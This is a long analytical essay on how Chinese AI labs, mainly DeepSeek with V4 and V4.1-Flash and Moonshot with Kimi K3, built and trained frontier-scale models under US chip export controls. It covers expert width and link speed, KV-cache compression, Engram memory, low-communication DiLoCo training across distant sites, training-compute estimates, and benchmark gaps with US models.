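| H800, NVLink | 200 GB/s | 819 TFLOP/s | 1,229 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |
| H100, NVLink | 450 GB/s | 1,843 TFLOP/s | 2,765 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |
| H20, InfiniBand | 50 GB/s | 205 TFLOP/s | 307 TFLOP/s | 296 TFLOP/s |

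With V4-Pro's experts, an H20 can hide all its transfers behind computation even over InfiniBand, which it could not do with V3's. The H20 calculates slowly, so it doesn't need fast links. The faster H800 still falls well short of hiding its transfers, so a limit on link speed would continue to slow a fast chip running V4.

The rule is stricter than necessary because no chip reaches its peak speed. When a model writes an answer, the chip also spends much of its time waiting for memory, which gives the transfers longer to finish. Only V4-Pro has the wider experts, as those in V4-Flash are the same width as V3's, 2,048.

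V4 also dropped V3's limit of four servers per token. DeepSeek writes that it redesigned how it spreads the model over chips to keep training efficient, but gives little detail. The limit had probably become less useful, because V4 picks six experts for each token instead of V3's eight. If DeepSeek still spread each layer over eight servers, a token with six random experts would go to 4.4 servers on average, barely more than the old limit.

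DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for this balance between computing and link speed, since faster links would bring little further benefit. It also warns that power may become a new bottleneck. Merging the stages keeps the arithmetic units, memory and links busy at the same time, so a chip may have to slow down to stay within its power limit.

### Compressing the text already read

A model that has processed a million tokens has a very large KV cache, and ordinary attention compares each new token with all of it. V4 uses two kinds of compressed attention in alternating layers.

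Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one cache entry. For each new token, a small part of the model that uses little compute scores these entries, and V4-Pro then reads only the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. After a million tokens, a compressed sparse attention layer has 250,000 entries, and a heavily compressed attention layer has about 7,800. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

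DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much KV cache. For V4-Flash, it estimates 10 per cent of the computation and 7 per cent of the cache.

The cache saving can be checked with a rough calculation. Each entry has 512 numbers, most of them stored in 8 bits, and takes 576 bytes. In a lightly compressed layer, an entry covers four tokens, which comes to 144 bytes per token, plus about 16 for scoring. In a heavily compressed layer, an entry covers 128 tokens, or 4.5 bytes per token. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first two of V4-Pro's 61 layers are heavily compressed and the rest alternate between the two types. The total is about 5 kilobytes per token, or 5 gigabytes for a million tokens. At V3's 70 kilobytes per token, the same text would take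 up 70 gigabytes, nearly all of an H800's memory.

These savings are largest for very long texts. With a short question, the cache is already small, and V4-Pro probably needs about a third more computation per token than V3.2 because it uses 49 billion parameters instead of 37 billion. The model also becomes less reliable as the text grows. Hugging Face reports that, on a test of finding particular passages in a long text, V4-Pro scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and 0.59 at a million. In DeepSeek's own results, it scores higher on this kind of test than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but lower than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

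DeepSeek also saved memory on the parameters by storing V4's experts in 4-bit numbers. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters fill roughly 0.8 terabytes, while V3's 671 billion, at one byte each, fill 0.67 terabytes. V4-Pro therefore has 2.4 times as many parameters in about a fifth more memory. On current chips, the 4-bit format doesn't make the arithmetic faster.

### Parameters outside high-bandwidth memory

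In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which compresses the cache further. Groups of layers share one cache, and the chip stores most of it in 4 bits. As a result, the part of the cache that must stay in HBM takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Most of the prompt also passes through only half of the model's 40 layers, which nearly halves the arithmetic for reading a prompt, the work the H20 is slowest at.

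Engram, an addition to the model, matters more for the HBM shortage because it moves some of the model's parameters out of HBM. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion ordinary parameters and another 196 billion in Engram tables. The tables hold information about sequences of two to four tokens, such as a name or a set phrase. When the model reads such a sequence, a fixed formula turns it into row numbers, and the model fetches those rows.

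The server can calculate these row numbers as soon as it has the text, so it can keep Engram rows in its ordinary memory and send them to the chip while the chip is still working on an earlier layer. Ordinary experts have to be in fast memory because the model chooses them layer by layer from its intermediate results.

Each token needs 2,048 one-byte numbers for each of the three sequence lengths, in two places in the model, which adds up to about 12 kilobytes. At 10,000 tokens per second, that is 0.12 GB/s, thousands of times less than a chip reads from its HBM.

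At one byte per parameter, the tables take up 196 gigabytes. In HBM they would fill twelve of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Huawei uses, more than an Ascend 910C contains. BIS's limit on HBM doesn't cover ordinary server memory, and several servers can share one copy of the tables. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes a common memory pool for this purpose.

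Larger tables also improve the model. In the original Engram paper, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), prediction errors fell steadily as the tables grew, with no extra computation. A developer short of HBM could therefore improve a model by buying cheaper memory.

But about three quarters of V4.1-Flash's parameters are ordinary ones that still belong in HBM. The saving also applies mainly to serving. When the model writes practice answers during reinforcement learning, DeepSeek keeps the tables in the chips' own memory because the servers' ordinary memory would otherwise run short.

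### Whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's test of the wave method on Ascend chips shows that at least one technique for coping with slow links works on Huawei's hardware, as Ben Thompson had expected in January 2025. V4 itself almost certainly runs on Ascend too. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had finished adapting the model for inference (serving users) on those chips. Sources disagree about its training.

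Huawei said hours after the release that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to the Reuters reporter Baptista, who adds that DeepSeek didn't say whether it had used Nvidia chips. Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* says "some of the V4's training process", which a reader could take to include V4-Pro. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* mentions only V4-Flash, but it takes the claim from Reuters, so it isn't independent confirmation.

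Others say that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips it could not have bought legally. A senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Reuters could not find out how the official knew. TechCentral.ie mentions reports that smugglers took apart thousands of Blackwell chips in third countries. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that "such smuggling seems farfetched".

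DeepSeek doesn't name its training hardware in the main text of its technical report, but the software it describes suggests that it used Nvidia chips. For example, DeepSeek changed the backward step of attention, which occurs only in training, so that training gives identical results every time. The new version gives separate storage to each streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the processor blocks on its chips.

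DeepSeek most likely trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips and did some of the work on V4-Flash, the smaller model, on Huawei chips. Huawei had a strong incentive to advertise a larger role, but it claimed only part of the work on V4-Flash. This also fits Epoch AI's account of DeepSeek's earlier failure to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips. It is unknown which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used. It could have had enough legal ones, since it owned H800s and H20s from before the bans.

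### Post-training on Ascend

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which is separate from DeepSeek, provides better evidence on how V4 trains on Huawei's chips. Its engineers used Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 to train the finished V4 models further to solve planning problems such as scheduling and transport. *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) reports that V4-Pro ran at 11.67 per cent utilisation with publicly available settings and at 34.22 per cent after the engineers optimised it.

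That is not far below the 38.9 per cent DeepSeek reached with V3 on H800s, although the two runs differ too much for a close comparison. The starting figure means that a customer who simply ran the available software would have got about a third of the performance from the same chips.

At the start, communication took 52 per cent of the chips' working time. Only about a seventh of this came from sending tokens to experts, the traffic that had worried DeepSeek most on the H800. The rest came mainly from splitting the model and its training data over many chips. For the expert traffic, by DeepSeek's rule, the CloudMatrix's 400 GB/s per chip would be enough for a chip running V4-Pro's experts at about 2,460 TFLOP/s, which is faster than even an H100.

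Limited memory was part of the reason for this splitting. Each processor had 64 gigabytes, half the memory of a 910C, which contains two processors. At first the engineers had to split each layer over four processors to make the model fit, whereas DeepSeek had avoided splitting layers on the H800. They later reduced this to two processors per layer, partly by arranging the experts separately. They also moved the running averages of the corrections into the servers' ordinary memory.

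They decided against a variant of V3's DualPipe schedule because each processor was already using 52 to 55 of its 64 gigabytes of memory, which left no room for the second copy of the parameters that the schedule needs. DualPipe mainly hides the traffic to the experts, and that traffic was no longer the biggest problem. So a method that compensated for slow links on one chip was of little use on a chip with fast links and less memory.

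The backward step of V4's sparse attention was also slow. It took more time than any other single operation, about 17 per cent of the total excluding communication, yet the arithmetic units were busy for only a tenth of that time. The processor spent the rest fetching scattered cache entries and working out where they were. V4's design saves arithmetic but requires scattered reads, which are slow on Ascend. With the help of an AI agent that rewrites and tests the code for such operations, the engineers made this step about 1.2 times as fast. They gained more by merging long chains of small operations, some of which became almost nine times as fast.

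None of this shows that a company could train V4 from scratch on Ascend. The institute's main test of stability was a run of V4-Flash on 128 processors, with 800 steps of at most about a million tokens each. The run finished without errors, but DeepSeek's original training of V4-Flash used about 38,000 times as much text.

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning on V4-Flash that the institute added in November. This kind of training uses one program to write answers and another to adjust the model, and on Ascend the two calculated slightly different numbers. Such differences can send a token to different experts and eventually ruin the training. The engineers traced them to two software faults and fixed both. The model's score on the institute's own set of 131 planning problems rose from 38 to 51 per cent, about six points above OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Chinese engineers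 can fix software faults like these without Nvidia's help, though finding them takes skill.

### The price of V4-Pro

DeepSeek still didn't have enough chips to serve its larger model. At launch, it said V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. The South China Morning Post reports that DeepSeek expected limits on how much V4 could process until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship large numbers of systems with its Ascend 950PR.

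At launch, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, about 12 times as much as V4-Flash at $0.28 (Fortune, 2026). V4-Pro uses 3.8 times as many parameters per token and has 5.6 times as many in total, so it probably cost DeepSeek four to six times as much to run. The rest of the price difference looks like a way of limiting demand. V4-Pro was still far cheaper than the American models in Fortune's comparison, for which Anthropic charged $25 and OpenAI charged $30.

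A month later DeepSeek permanently cut V4-Pro's price by 75 per cent. The top rate fell from 24 yuan to 6 yuan (about $0.83) per million tokens, according to Digital Pakistan. That is around three times V4-Flash's launch price, so the extra charge for scarcity had disappeared. DeepSeek didn't confirm whether more Ascend chips had made the cut possible, and the cut came before the large deliveries were due. DeepSeek may have received some chips early, found that fewer customers than expected wanted V4-Pro, or accepted low profits to win market share.

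DeepSeek's launch statement is still the best direct evidence for Heim and Huang's prediction that the controls would limit how many users Chinese companies can serve. It is stronger evidence than Liang's 2024 complaint because it concerns a particular product and lost DeepSeek some business. The price cut suggests that the shortage was less severe than the first price implied, or didn't last.

### More efficient, with more computing

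The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives an estimate of V4-Pro's training:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is three times V3's figure. The table also includes the two Flash models, assuming that V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters per token in training, as it does when generating answers.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Compared with V3 |
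|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |

The estimates leave out experiments, the training after the main run and some of the arithmetic in attention, but including them is unlikely to change the models' ranking.

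DeepSeek trained V4-Flash more efficiently than its earlier models. Before fine-tuning, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, although its training took about a quarter less computation than V3's. V4.1-Flash was more efficient still. DeepSeek rates it about level with V4-Pro before fine-tuning, but it took less than half as much computation to train.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro as well as V4-Flash, though it might have stopped at V4-Flash if efficiency could replace chips. By DeepSeek's own estimate, even V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best American models. The two V4 models together took 3.7 times as much computation to train as V3, which fits Amodei's argument that companies reinvest what they save.

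It also shows why DeepSeek would still want more chips. V3's main training run took 54 days on 2,048 H800s. At the same speed, those chips would have needed more than five months to train V4-Pro, and DeepSeek would have needed about 6,000 H800s to finish in 54 days.

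## Training across distant sites with little communication

DeepSeek trained V3 in a single cluster with a fast network between its servers. Google DeepMind has published methods for training one model at several distant sites, over connections hundreds of times slower than ordinary training needs. Other developers have since built on these methods and cut the traffic further.

### How DiLoCo works

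When several groups of servers train one model in the usual way, they average their corrections after every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site take hundreds of steps alone before it exchanges anything. A round of training goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for, say, 500 steps with AdamW, a standard method that keeps running averages of past corrections.
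3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. This gives the net change over all 500 steps, one number per parameter.
4. The sites exchange their net changes and average them.
5. A second program, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the starting parameters. It also adds part of the change from earlier rounds (Nesterov momentum), so that movement in a consistent direction builds up. All sites continue from the result.

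The net change contains as much data as the correction from a single step, so exchanging it every 500 steps instead of every step cuts traffic 500-fold. But because each copy learns from different text, the copies can drift apart, and averaging them can then produce a poor model.

This was not a problem in the 2023 experiments. With eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same amount of text and computation. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, and V3 has about 1,700 times as many.

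### The traffic for a model of V3's size

V3's main training took about 235,000 steps of 20 seconds each. If DeepSeek had split the training between distant sites, each site would have sent 1.34 terabytes per exchange, assuming two bytes for each of the model's 671 billion parameters.

| | Exchange every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | 235,000 | 470 |
| Total sent by each site | 315,000 TB | 630 TB |
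| Average speed in one direction | 540 Gbit/s | 1.1 Gbit/s |

A link of 1.1 Gbit/s would still be too slow in practice. In the original DiLoCo, the sites stop training during an exchange, and at that speed each exchange would take as long as the 500 steps before it, about 2.8 hours. Cutting the pause to ten minutes would require an 18 Gbit/s link at each site, which would be idle most of the time.

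### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes meant to avoid this pause. The sites exchange a few layers at a time, in rotation. They keep training while the data travel, and merge the averaged layers into their own when they arrive. They also send each number in only four bits.

The main test used two copies of a billion-parameter model, which exchanged each layer every 100 steps. Ordinary training moved 441 terabytes over 25 billion tokens, while the new method moved 1.1, or 400 times less. Exchanging less often accounts for a factor of 100, and sending each number in fewer bits accounts for the other factor of four. Over a 1 Gbit/s link, ordinary training would have taken 109 hours and the new method 53 minutes. The resulting models performed about equally well, with a loss of 2.67 for ordinary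 training and 2.66 for the new method.

The second change is risky without the other two. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested it alone on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the data arriving five steps late. Training broke down after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. Exchanging only a few layers at a time seems to be what keeps training stable.

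### How much quality is lost

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured how the drop in quality depends on model size and the number of sites. The table shows how much higher or lower the model's loss on new text was with the low-communication method than with ordinary training on the same amount of text. The sites synchronized every 30 steps.

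| Parameters | Two sites | Four sites | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. This is clearly true up to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four sites, DiLoCo's penalty was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. This may be because the two largest models used predicted settings instead of carefully tuned ones.

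Making up for a one per cent higher loss takes a lot of computation, because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from these results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites, far beyond the data, suggests that training would need six times as much computation as at a single site.

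### Public runs over the internet

Several small companies have used such methods to train models on chips at many sites. The FLOP figures in this table follow from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chips and sites | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10²² |
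| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not reported | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 sites on average, with at least 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five data centres | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these by computation. Anyone with the right chips could join, and a program checked whether each contribution improved the model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each site compressed its updates by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. That took 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. The site added whatever it hadn't sent to its next update. The sites also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so the total reduction was about 4,400-fold.

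Each update was about 2 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues report that 20 sites exchanged updates in 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, with downloads limited to 500 Mbit/s per node. But at that speed a site would need ten minutes to download the other 19 updates. The limit probably applied to each of a site's eight chips, which would give the site about 4 Gbit/s in total, still an ordinary connection for a data centre.

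Nobody trained Covenant-72B at a single site for comparison, so the loss in quality from training it across distant sites is unknown. The model is roughly level with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. It scores higher than Llama on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1 to 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (80.6 to 84.3). Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

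Basic DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which is why Covenant's sites needed eight large chips each. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes an alternative in which each chip holds only some of the layers and passes intermediate results to the next chip over the internet. The company Macrocosmos compressed those results 64-fold and trained at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in one place. It stopped after two days to save money, so Orion-100B used about 700 times less computation than Covenant-72B, despite having more parameters. The run therefore provides evidence about training speed but little about the quality of a finished model. An earlier variant of DiLoCo also split the model within each site, and Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 418* that its developers tested it on 107 billion parameters.

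Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites because chips can generate the practice answers separately, using a copy of the model that may be a few training steps old. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, which collected answers from more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

### Google's results from 2026

In earlier versions of DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest one. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this requirement. A central program collects layers from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down can rejoin later.

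A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens across eight groups of chips averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. On image tests it averaged 58.8, compared with 58.7. The method also worked for mixture-of-experts models, though the largest used only 3.8 billion parameters per token, a tenth as many as V3.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centres, its method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training.

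Splitting the chips into separate groups also keeps one broken chip from stopping the whole run. In Google's simulation, where each chip fails about once a year, using eight groups raises the share of useful time from 88 to 98 per cent for a run on 150,000 chips, and from 58 to 88 per cent for a run on 1.2 million. The gain is therefore largest for whoever has the most chips, currently American companies.

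Chinese companies might gain more from the ability to mix different chips in one training run. Google did this with two generations of its own chips, without losing quality or making the faster ones wait. A company with old Nvidia chips and new Ascends would like to do the same, but that is harder because the two need different software and can give slightly different results for the same calculation.

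### The distance from the leading models

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Even V3 used seven times as much as Covenant-72B, and V4-Pro used 20 times as much. The gap to the newest models is probably larger, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and the training computation for leading models has grown about fivefold a year.

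Epoch AI found that the computation used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. It calculated that these runs would catch up with the leading models in five and a half years if both growth trends continued, but doubted that they would. The latest runs support that doubt. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier. That is growth of around fivefold a year, no faster than that of the leading models.

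Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle to training across distant sites is finding enough chips, and expects the bandwidth problem to be solvable for much larger runs. Its comparison is Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, which at its peak speed could have done a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is twice V4-Pro's total but a small fraction of Grok 4's.

For export controls, large companies with several data centres of their own matter more than volunteers do, and they can often afford fast links between sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, and cites Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who says that Microsoft has signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* expects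 developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they split their training runs. The companies that could train a leading model with DiLoCo have thus had little need to, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the method would fail at that size.

### Inside each site

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between sites. Within a site, the chips still exchange data at every layer. The H800's slower links affected this traffic, so DiLoCo does not help a chip with slow NVLink. In V3's training, sending tokens to their experts and back moved 600 to 800 terabytes across the cluster in the forward pass of every step, whereas a site using DiLoCo would send 1.34 terabytes once every 500 steps.

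The method doesn't save memory either, because each site needs enough to train the whole model. For a model of V3's size, that is 10.7 terabytes at the typical 16 bytes per parameter, or the entire memory of 134 H100s. DiLoCo also stores each parameter's value at the start of the round and its momentum in the outer optimiser. A site can keep most of these extra values in ordinary server memory and fetch a few layers at a time. Douillard and colleagues estimate that high-bandwidth memory use then rises by only about 2 per cent for a model with 100 billion parameters, so DiLoCo would make a country's shortage of it only slightly worse.

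The total computation doesn't fall either. Suppose a company has eight sites with 5,000 chips each, and only slow links between them. Without DiLoCo, its largest training run can use 5,000 chips. With DiLoCo, the run can use all 40,000. After the penalty Epoch AI calculated for eight sites, the result is about as good as with 27,000 chips in one place, a more than fivefold improvement for that one model. But the company still has 40,000 chips, and they can't run experiments or serve users while they train this model.

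DiLoCo would therefore make a limit on links between data centres almost useless. To have much effect, the limit would have to be below a few Gbit/s, a speed that data centres can get from ordinary internet connections. BIS has never set such a limit, and its rule of November 2026 counts the computing power of linked data centres together. Epoch AI sees a wider problem for any regulation that depends on finding large data centres, because developers could train some models without one. Controls on the number of chips or HBM stacks that a country can buy don't have this weakness, because connecting distant chips doesn't add to their number.

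## Kimi K3 and the gap between Chinese and US models

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, on 16 July, Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with roughly 300 employees, announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) with 2.8 trillion parameters. It came within three points of the best US model on a widely used index. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* describes the reaction, which resembled the response to DeepSeek in January 2025. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that the export controls and US spending on data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

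### A larger model

According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 104 billion parameters for each token, more than twice as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro does. Each layer has 896 experts, and each token goes to 16 of them, plus two that every token uses.

In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 replaces ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which stores information in a table of fixed size instead of a KV cache that grows with the text. For each token, the method weakens the table's old contents, removes whatever the table already holds for a similar token, and adds the new information. The table can't return an exact passage from far back in the text, so the other 24 layers keep full attention, with the compressed KV cache that DeepSeek introduced in V2.

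*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates the memory this takes. The 24 full-attention layers add about 28 kilobytes per token, and the tables in the other 69 take up about 230 megabytes in total, however long the text is. A text of a million tokens therefore needs about 28 gigabytes, compared with 107 if every layer used full attention. V4-Pro needs only about 5, so Moonshot saved less memory than DeepSeek did. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, K3's design uses more memory than full attention.

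K3 also halves the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, from 7,168 to 3,584, before sending it to the experts. Moonshot's previous model, K2, sent each token to eight experts at full length. K3 sends it to 16 at half length, so each layer has twice as many active experts with the same traffic. Total traffic still grew because K3 has about 50% more layers. Under DeepSeek's rule for link speed, K3's experts need the same ratio of computing to bandwidth as V4-Pro's because they have the same width.

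### The 2.5-fold efficiency gain

Moonshot AI reports in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's new architecture, training methods and data together make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, this means K2's recipe needs about 2.5 times as many FLOP to reach the same loss on text held back from training. Part of the gain comes from letting each layer fetch the results of earlier groups of layers directly, instead of receiving only a running sum. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) attributes a factor of 1.25 to this change. If the gains multiply, the other changes together contributed a factor of about two.

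Moonshot published the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) a year before K3, and a 2.5-fold gain in that time is slightly less than the threefold gain that Epoch AI considers normal for this stage of training. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and a measurement of loss misses any improvement in reinforcement learning. Still, by Moonshot's own figure, the company seems to be keeping up with the trend, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a breakthrough in efficiency made up for its lack of chips.

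### Twenty thousand Nvidia chips

Moonshot did not name its training hardware in the announcement. According to the footnotes, it ran two of the benchmarks on H20s, including one that is usually run on H100s. Moonshot also had K3 write faster software for Nvidia's Hopper chips and for a chip from an unnamed "alternative vendor". Moonshot evidently has access to H20s, but it may have trained K3 on other chips.

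The figure of 20,000 chips comes from a Bloomberg report of 31 July, based on anonymous sources, so the many articles that repeat it are not independent evidence. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba, one of its largest investors, to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, which provide a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models. The Next Web, citing the same report, goes further and says Moonshot trained K3 on those chips. It adds that Bloomberg's sources identified them as H200s, and that Alibaba disputes the type of chip but not the deal.

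The White House says that Moonshot also went through Thailand to use Blackwell chips, which BIS does not allow China to buy. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* also reports that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, and that it would need more of the restricted ones for K4. BIS has, however, considered licences for H200s since January 2026. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the chip, that loosening may have helped Moonshot train K3.

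A cluster of this size would have been enough. The calculation needs an amount of training text, and 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, is a reasonable guess:

6 × 104 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Running at 35 per cent of their peak speed, 20,000 H200s would finish in about five weeks. That cluster would be ten times the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3, and its chips have faster links and more memory, so K3 is much weaker evidence than V3 about what engineers can do with restricted hardware. But if this guess is right, K3 took only about 4 per cent of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, which was a year older.

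Meituan, another Chinese company, best known for food delivery, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese-made chips, Fortune (2026) reports. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the analyst Paul Triolo told the magazine that such a run would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began. DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips, so this is progress, though a model's size doesn't show how good it is or how many chip-hours the run wasted.

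### Results at release

K3's distance from the US models depended heavily on the test.

| Test | Kimi K3 | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests | 57.1 | 59.9 (Claude Fable 5), 58.9 (GPT-5.6 Sol), 55.7 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| WebDev Arena, in which people compare websites without knowing which model made them | 1,678 | 1,634 (Claude Fable 5) |
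| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions, without tools | 43.5% | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5), 49.8% (Claude Opus 4.8), 44.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Writing programs that exploit security flaws | 32.2% | 76.2% (average of top models) |

The exam scores are from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The last row is from a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, as reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In that test, K3 beat Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open model, but failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks.

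Moonshot wrote that K3 "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though its own benchmark results look more favourable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counts 35 benchmarks published at launch and finds K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. However, a company chooses which benchmarks to publish, and some of K3's wins are doubtful. On one long coding test, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Fable 5's safeguards triggered a fallback in 35 per cent of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

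SemiAnalysis's claim still narrowly holds, since K3 did not reach the frontier. But the reason it gave looks weaker, because a laboratory that was simply too short of computing power should not have come this close.

### Months and points

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model ranks among the strongest open-weight models on the Progress Index. The article also reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of an earlier US model within 93 days but was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed US models on the Intelligence Index.

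K3 had been 2.8 points behind in July. Measured in points, then, the gap had quadrupled in under five months, while a lag of 93 days is about as short as any estimate for 2026. Both can be true, because the two measures are connected by the speed at which the leaders improve:

lag in months = difference in points ÷ points the leaders gain per month

A Chinese model that is three months behind the best US model trails it by three points if US progress is one point a month, but by 12 points if US progress speeds up to four points a month. US companies released several much stronger models that autumn, so the gap in points probably widened in roughly this way.

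The 93 days and the 11 to 12 points don't fit the formula neatly because they come from different indices, and Artificial Analysis changes its tests over time. In *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 in April, but the top score in July was Fable 5's 59.9, so the scale must have shifted in between. It may have shifted again by December. A lag measured at release also keeps growing until the next release. By early December, K3.1 Pro was about six weeks old, and more than four months had passed since a US model first reached its level.

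The right measure of the gap is the lag in months if the controls are meant to delay a dangerous capability, or the difference in ability if they are meant to keep the United States ahead. However, nobody knows how much a one-point difference on an index matters in practice.

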